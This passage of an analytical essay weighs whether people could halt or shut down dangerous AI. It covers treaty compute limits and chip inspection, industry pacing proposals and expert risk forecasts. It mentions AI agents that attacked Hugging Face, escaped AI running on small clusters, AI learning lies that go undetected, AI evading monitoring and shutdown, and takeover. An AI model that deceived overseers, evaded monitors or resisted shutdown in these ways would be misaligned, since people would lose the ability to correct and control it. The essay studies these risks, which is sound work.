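Further training of an existing model would be capped at a lower level, 10<sup>23</sup> operations. These limits are so strict that developers could not legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about where the danger line lay made cooperation collapse. A treaty limit would at least give governments a definite line to watch, even if the real one stayed unknown.

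To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing ones through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s (around $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report from the chips themselves.

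The figure of 16 makes cheating slow, because 16 H100s doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations per second each would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A cheat could connect many small clusters, so the draft also limits each cluster's memory and counts machines with fast links between them as one cluster.

Research restrictions cover the other way of making AI more capable, finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The draft exempts safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

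The United States and China would initially make up the executive council, which would appoint the head of a technical body. In an emergency, the head could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country caught racing towards superintelligence would face diplomacy and sanctions first, and then, if necessary, action to disrupt its project.

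### Cheaper training

The limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. Suppose a secret project wanted to train a model equivalent to one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today, and wanted to finish within a year. The number of H100s it needed would depend on how well the research ban worked:

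| Years into the halt | If methods keep improving threefold a year | If the ban slows this to 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 290 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 33 | 3,200 |

Inspectors have a good chance of finding 7,900 chips, which would draw about 11 megawatts, but almost no chance of finding 33. A halt that limited only computing power might therefore fail within five years. The rest of the scheme would depend on the research ban, which looks like the most intrusive part and is also the hardest to verify. Biologists in the Soviet programme did forbidden work behind a civilian front for years, and a researcher with a new idea about training needs less equipment, though testing the idea still takes chips.

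Models that already exist pose a related problem. Sixteen H100s can run the trillion-parameter model described earlier, so a cluster small enough to need no monitoring could host a copy of an escaped AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need more invasive controls once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe just by running. They judged in 2025 that their plan would work if adopted promptly, but each stronger model since then makes that judgement less reliable.

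### Secrets, power and war

Governments and companies will not want rivals to inspect their chips. A recent assessment shows that secrecy limits inspection even between friendly parties. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Chinese officials would hardly accept conclusions about an American laboratory with so much of the key evidence withheld.

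But inspectors may not need to learn everything. A device that could show whether a chip was training a model or only running one would reveal much less than a company's research notes. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to its own risk staff's, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This could make later inspections easier to accept, though admitting inspectors from a rival power would be a much bigger step.

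The draft would concentrate a lot of authority in Washington and Beijing. Its council would decide only by consensus, including on whether to inspect suspect sites. Those rules alone would let either country block an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could block action in the Security Council, though the other could still use its own satellites and spies or threaten to leave. Smaller countries would depend on both for access to chips, and governments could misuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that the scheme creates some risk of authoritarianism, but answer that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That seems a fair reply if one expects superintelligence soon, but much less so otherwise.

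Enforcement could also start a war. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an ordinary violation or an intelligence error could look like an attempt to destroy humanity. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. Scher and colleagues include a procedure for settling disputes before anyone attacks. A race could also lead to war, because a government that thought its rival was months from superintelligence might attack to prevent it. The halt therefore adds less danger than it first appears to, but it needs very reliable evidence about who is cheating.

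### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later it had more than 1,300 (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

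The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's signed. He found it conspicuous that almost no one signed from SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

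The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They did not set a limit, say what should trigger one, or ask anyone to slow down yet. A public appeal in October 2025 had gone much further, calling for a halt to work on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe (Fortune, 2025). Nate Soares, whose institute drafted the treaty, called the new statement decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it understated the danger.

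The modest wording attracted people who disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

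Critics can reasonably ask why Amodei needs Washington's help when he could order his own company to stop tomorrow. The signatories answer that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that companies want a neutral body to confirm that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also mentioned competition law, which rivals may break by agreeing to hold back products.

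The answer is convincing about a lasting halt, because if one company left, the others would keep racing, possibly with less careful people in front. It is less convincing about smaller steps, since OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months and remained near the front. It also doesn't explain why the companies have not each promised to stop if all the others verifiably do. A company making that promise would give up nothing unless the others accepted it, and their responses would show who was holding out. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for developers to stop together when tests found dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a company should pause in those circumstances.

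Some companies moved closer to a commitment in the autumn. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf nevertheless distrusted a plan from the man whose company was winning, and doubted that the industry should police itself. By December, Amodei's proposals for legislation had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

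### A speed limit and its speedometer

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more definite proposal for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would promise not to pass a given level of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, and described limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

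They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves little time to agree on those details.

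OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers usually use its logarithm, called loss. Unlike a limit on the calculations used in training, a limit on loss would not become outdated when training became more efficient, because loss measures the result.

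Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but he had three objections to using loss as the limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the scores he used for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability:

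| Model | Loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o and o3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o and o1 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, meaning better prediction | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, which was more capable.

His second objection was that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third was that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's point that companies could spend the time under a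 limit finding better training methods and then jump ahead when it lifted.

Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but they would give companies more to argue about, and most of the numbers would come from tests that developers run on their own machines. Arms control treaties, by contrast, mostly counted things like missile silos, which a rival could photograph from space. Companies could adopt shared limits much sooner than governments could locate every chip, but without outside checks they would have to rely on trust, which failed with biological weapons.

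### Could America ban superintelligence by itself?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to impose a halt by law rather than rely on promises. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that existing products already have these traits. Any ban that covers only superintelligence would apply too late, but any that covers the steps towards it will also catch useful systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

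An American ban would solve the problem the employees complained about, at least among American companies, since none would have to stop alone and courts could punish any that cheated. It would not directly restrain China, which Scher and colleagues estimate could catch up in about six months. Congress could reduce that risk by adding a condition like the Montreal Protocol's, under which the ban would take effect only once China had passed an equivalent law and both countries had accepted inspections.

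## How likely do experts think an effective response is?

Few experts have estimated the chance that governments would agree to such a ban, or that people would manage any other joint defence against a dangerous AI. Most published forecasts address related questions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how often very costly AI failures would grow until humanity lost control. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chances of mass death and extinction. Surveys in 2026 covered narrower events, such as a government restricting the release of a model.

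A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on both how dangerous AI will be and how well people will respond, so you can't work out either one from the forecast alone. Suppose one person thinks a grave AI emergency is 20% likely and that people would have a 10% chance of failing to stop it. Another thinks an emergency is only 2.5% likely but that people would have an 80% chance of failing. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, though the first is much more confident that people would stop an emergency.

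### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By that he meant, roughly, an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) sets out both groups of figures:

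| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Agents that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
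| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

The fifth premise depends most on whether people can correct the problem. Carlsmith's 40% implies a 60% chance that people would keep some control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. This is about as close as any well-known estimate comes to the question, but it also includes cases where the AI fails because it isn't capable enough or because other AIs get in its way. Human response also affects the fourth premise. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion-dollar failure, partly because he expected people to learn from smaller failures first.

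He warned that his total moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had lost confidence in people or had come to expect dangerous AI sooner.

Twelve people reviewed the original estimate, and eleven of them put a number on the fifth premise. Their answers ran from far below 1% to 95%, with a median of 50%. Five of them show how differently people can reach a total:

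| Reviewer | AI does over $1 trillion of damage | Humanity then loses power | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

If Carlsmith's other five numbers stayed the same, Thorstad's estimate for the fifth premise would give an overall risk of about 0.06%, and Kokotajlo's would give 12%, almost 200 times as high.

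The anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, were both optimistic that people would correct the problem, but at different stages. The reviewer expected warnings and corrections to prevent the trillion-dollar failure. The 90% reflects the reviewer's view that if they didn't, people were probably beyond help. Aschenbrenner thought an expensive failure fairly likely but expected people to recover from it.

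### Older forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median expert also gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Some of that gap may come from who took part, since about 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

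*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why such groups disagree. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement.

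Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement. Three were about AI: how soon it would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The fourth was how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would give people time to react.

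One of the questions most likely to change minds was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did not meet that description, because they still ran on machines OpenAI could switch off.

The participants made these estimates before AI agents could do much, and before any developer had admitted to a break-in or paused its training.

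### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a panel of AI experts more practical questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. That didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released them.

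The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put this at 62% by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying those medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. So the experts seem to think a government is about three times as likely to restrict a release by 2030 as AI is to cause a major disaster by about the same time. This is a mildly encouraging sign that governments can act on a forecast of harm. But holding back one product is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt, and the institute's respondents disagreed about whether governments would need to do even that, since some expected companies to hold back dangerous models voluntarily.

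The median expert on the panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI advanced rapidly up to 2030, and 1% if it advanced slowly. Respondents said the risk was higher with fast progress because society would have less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before so many people died.

At about the same time, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy specialists and received 362 responses, mostly from North America (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Respondents rated how coherent the world's rules for AI would be in 2035, where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. The median answer was 29. Yet more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, while 9% thought it would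 make little difference.

The specialists therefore expect failure by default but improvement after a shock. The survey measured only the direction of the change, so a rise from 29 to 40 would count as improvement but still fall far short of a working halt. More than half also thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment the rules, and an accident that each country blamed on the other could help start such a conflict.

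Both surveys closed before OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither gives a probability for a treaty, a halt or the shutdown of an escaped AI.

### Why some expect people to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could learn enough from a warning even if they took it seriously. Their site *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable causes and changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer can't trace the fault in the same way, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. They add that each escape attempt makes the next one less newsworthy, so people may treat the one that succeeds as old news.

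This argument is a strong reason not to rely on repairs after an accident, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could stop a dangerous AI, because they can stop a machine they don't understand. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers grounded civilian flights across the United States before anyone had worked out the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they want governments to stop AI development now.

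Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He said then that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In a Toronto lecture in November, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would make the decisions and nobody could overrule them. He called takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

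In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. The gap between those estimates depends on how much restraint he expects, which he didn't quantify. For example, if slowing down would cut a three-year risk from 50% to 20%, someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of slowing down would put the overall risk at 40%.

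His reasons concern several of the five steps of a defence. He doubts that developers assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Attribution could fail because an AI would play people off against one another. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that people in the street wouldn't know whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame. A slowdown might not last, because a rival could steal the models or methods and carry on.

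For that last reason, he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which could take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). But he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, so he seems to think persuading people would be harder than carrying out the pause.

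### Why others expect correction

Carlsmith described a more hopeful scenario, in which AI failures get worse gradually and people contain each one. In this scenario, companies recall products, legislators pass laws, and a very frightening failure leads to worldwide bans that nobody would have considered beforehand. Like Grace, he cited human cloning and nuclear power as cases of restraint. Barnett expects rules to tighten as AI grows stronger, for a similar reason.

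Aschenbrenner thought correcting a dangerous AI would be relatively easy because power would be spread among many actors, who would have good cybersecurity, control of the chips and help from other AI systems. He made exceptions for a sudden leap in AI ability and for many AIs deceiving people in the same way for a long time.

Carlsmith also warned that the hopeful story could fail, because punishing an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. A more capable AI is better at judging which lies will go undetected. Failures might then become rarer while the danger grew, and people would think they had solved the problem.

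### Disagreements about AI and about people

Soares, who put the risk by 2070 above 77%, thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do enormous damage and people could still stop it. If he is right, even a very competent government would get little practice. Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on the range being wide. They disagree about AI, so better evidence about how people behave in disasters wouldn't settle the question.

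Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how well people would respond to a warning. Soares expects governments to respond badly even to a clear one, whereas Carlsmith thought a frightened world might well respond effectively. One way to separate the two issues is to imagine AI taking ten years to go from its first trillion-dollar accident to being unstoppable. Anyone who still expects disaster under that assumption is mainly pessimistic about people, or about whether the technical problem can be solved.

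Christiano's forecast depends a good deal on how fast AI advances. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability until 2030. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that date already looks cautious, but these agents are still far from superintelligence.

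Superforecasters' lower estimates of risk don't seem to come from doubting that capable AI is coming. They expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the comparison with Carlsmith, they were also more worried than he was about the first three premises, but much more optimistic about whether AI would do great damage and whether people would fail to contain it.

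### Putting numbers on the five steps

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, a defence succeeds about 33% of the time, and if each has a 90% chance, about 59%. For a defence to have a 50% chance overall, each step needs a chance of about 87%.

In practice the steps aren't equally hard, and which one is hardest depends on the task. The following numbers are guesses, meant to show how such an estimate works. Each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

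| Step | Agreed halt before any disaster | Shutdown on the developer's machines | Shutdown after the AI has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Identify the cause | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Decide | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Carry out | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Keep to it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All five | 7% | 55% | 5% |

The chance that governments would decide on a halt is estimated at 0.3 because in 2026 they chose talks over limits. For the spread-out AI, the chance of carrying out a shutdown is also estimated at 0.3, because so many owners would have to act and because players in a Washington exercise agreed on a shutdown but still took months over it. Raising the chance of deciding on a halt from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the halt's overall chance to 13%, while being certain to notice the danger would barely change it.

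An estimate like this goes wrong if it treats the five steps as independent, because the same things affect all of them. A well-prepared government is likely to do well at every step, and an AI that can hide evidence makes every step harder. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well prepared, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or badly prepared, with a 65% chance. The average chance at each step is 80%, which would give a 33% chance of completing all five if the steps were independent. The chance in this example is about 44%, because early successes are evidence that the world is well prepared. After four successes, the chance of success at the fifth step is about 90%.

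Having several routes to success also helps. A company might stop on its own, governments might agree on a halt, or a failed shutdown might leave time for another attempt. Three independent routes with a 33% chance each would give about a 70% chance that at least one worked. Backups help less when the same causes affect every route, and they don't help at all if the first failure is fatal. In the example with two possible worlds, at least one of three routes would work about 65% of the time, compared with 83% for three unrelated routes with the same 44% chance each.

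Long chains of probabilities can also mislead because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Five steps at 90% each give a total of 59%. If someone split each step in two and gave all ten 90%, the total would fall to 35% without any new evidence. The superforecasters' figures may show a related effect. Multiplying their medians for Carlsmith's six premises gives about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median for the whole, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake, but a fivefold difference is a reason to check a chain against a direct guess.

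Sienicki and Sienicki (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026) treat the failure of human intervention as a separate step and decline to give a probability of extinction. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, each with its own causes and safeguards, and that multiplying the same list of factors for all of them would hide these differences.

The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the chain describes. Carlsmith listed what must happen for a catastrophe, so extra steps make catastrophe look less likely. Eli Lifland objected in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this framing may have led Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk. He preferred to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. The five steps of a defence have the opposite bias. They list what must go right, so extra steps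 make humanity look less capable.
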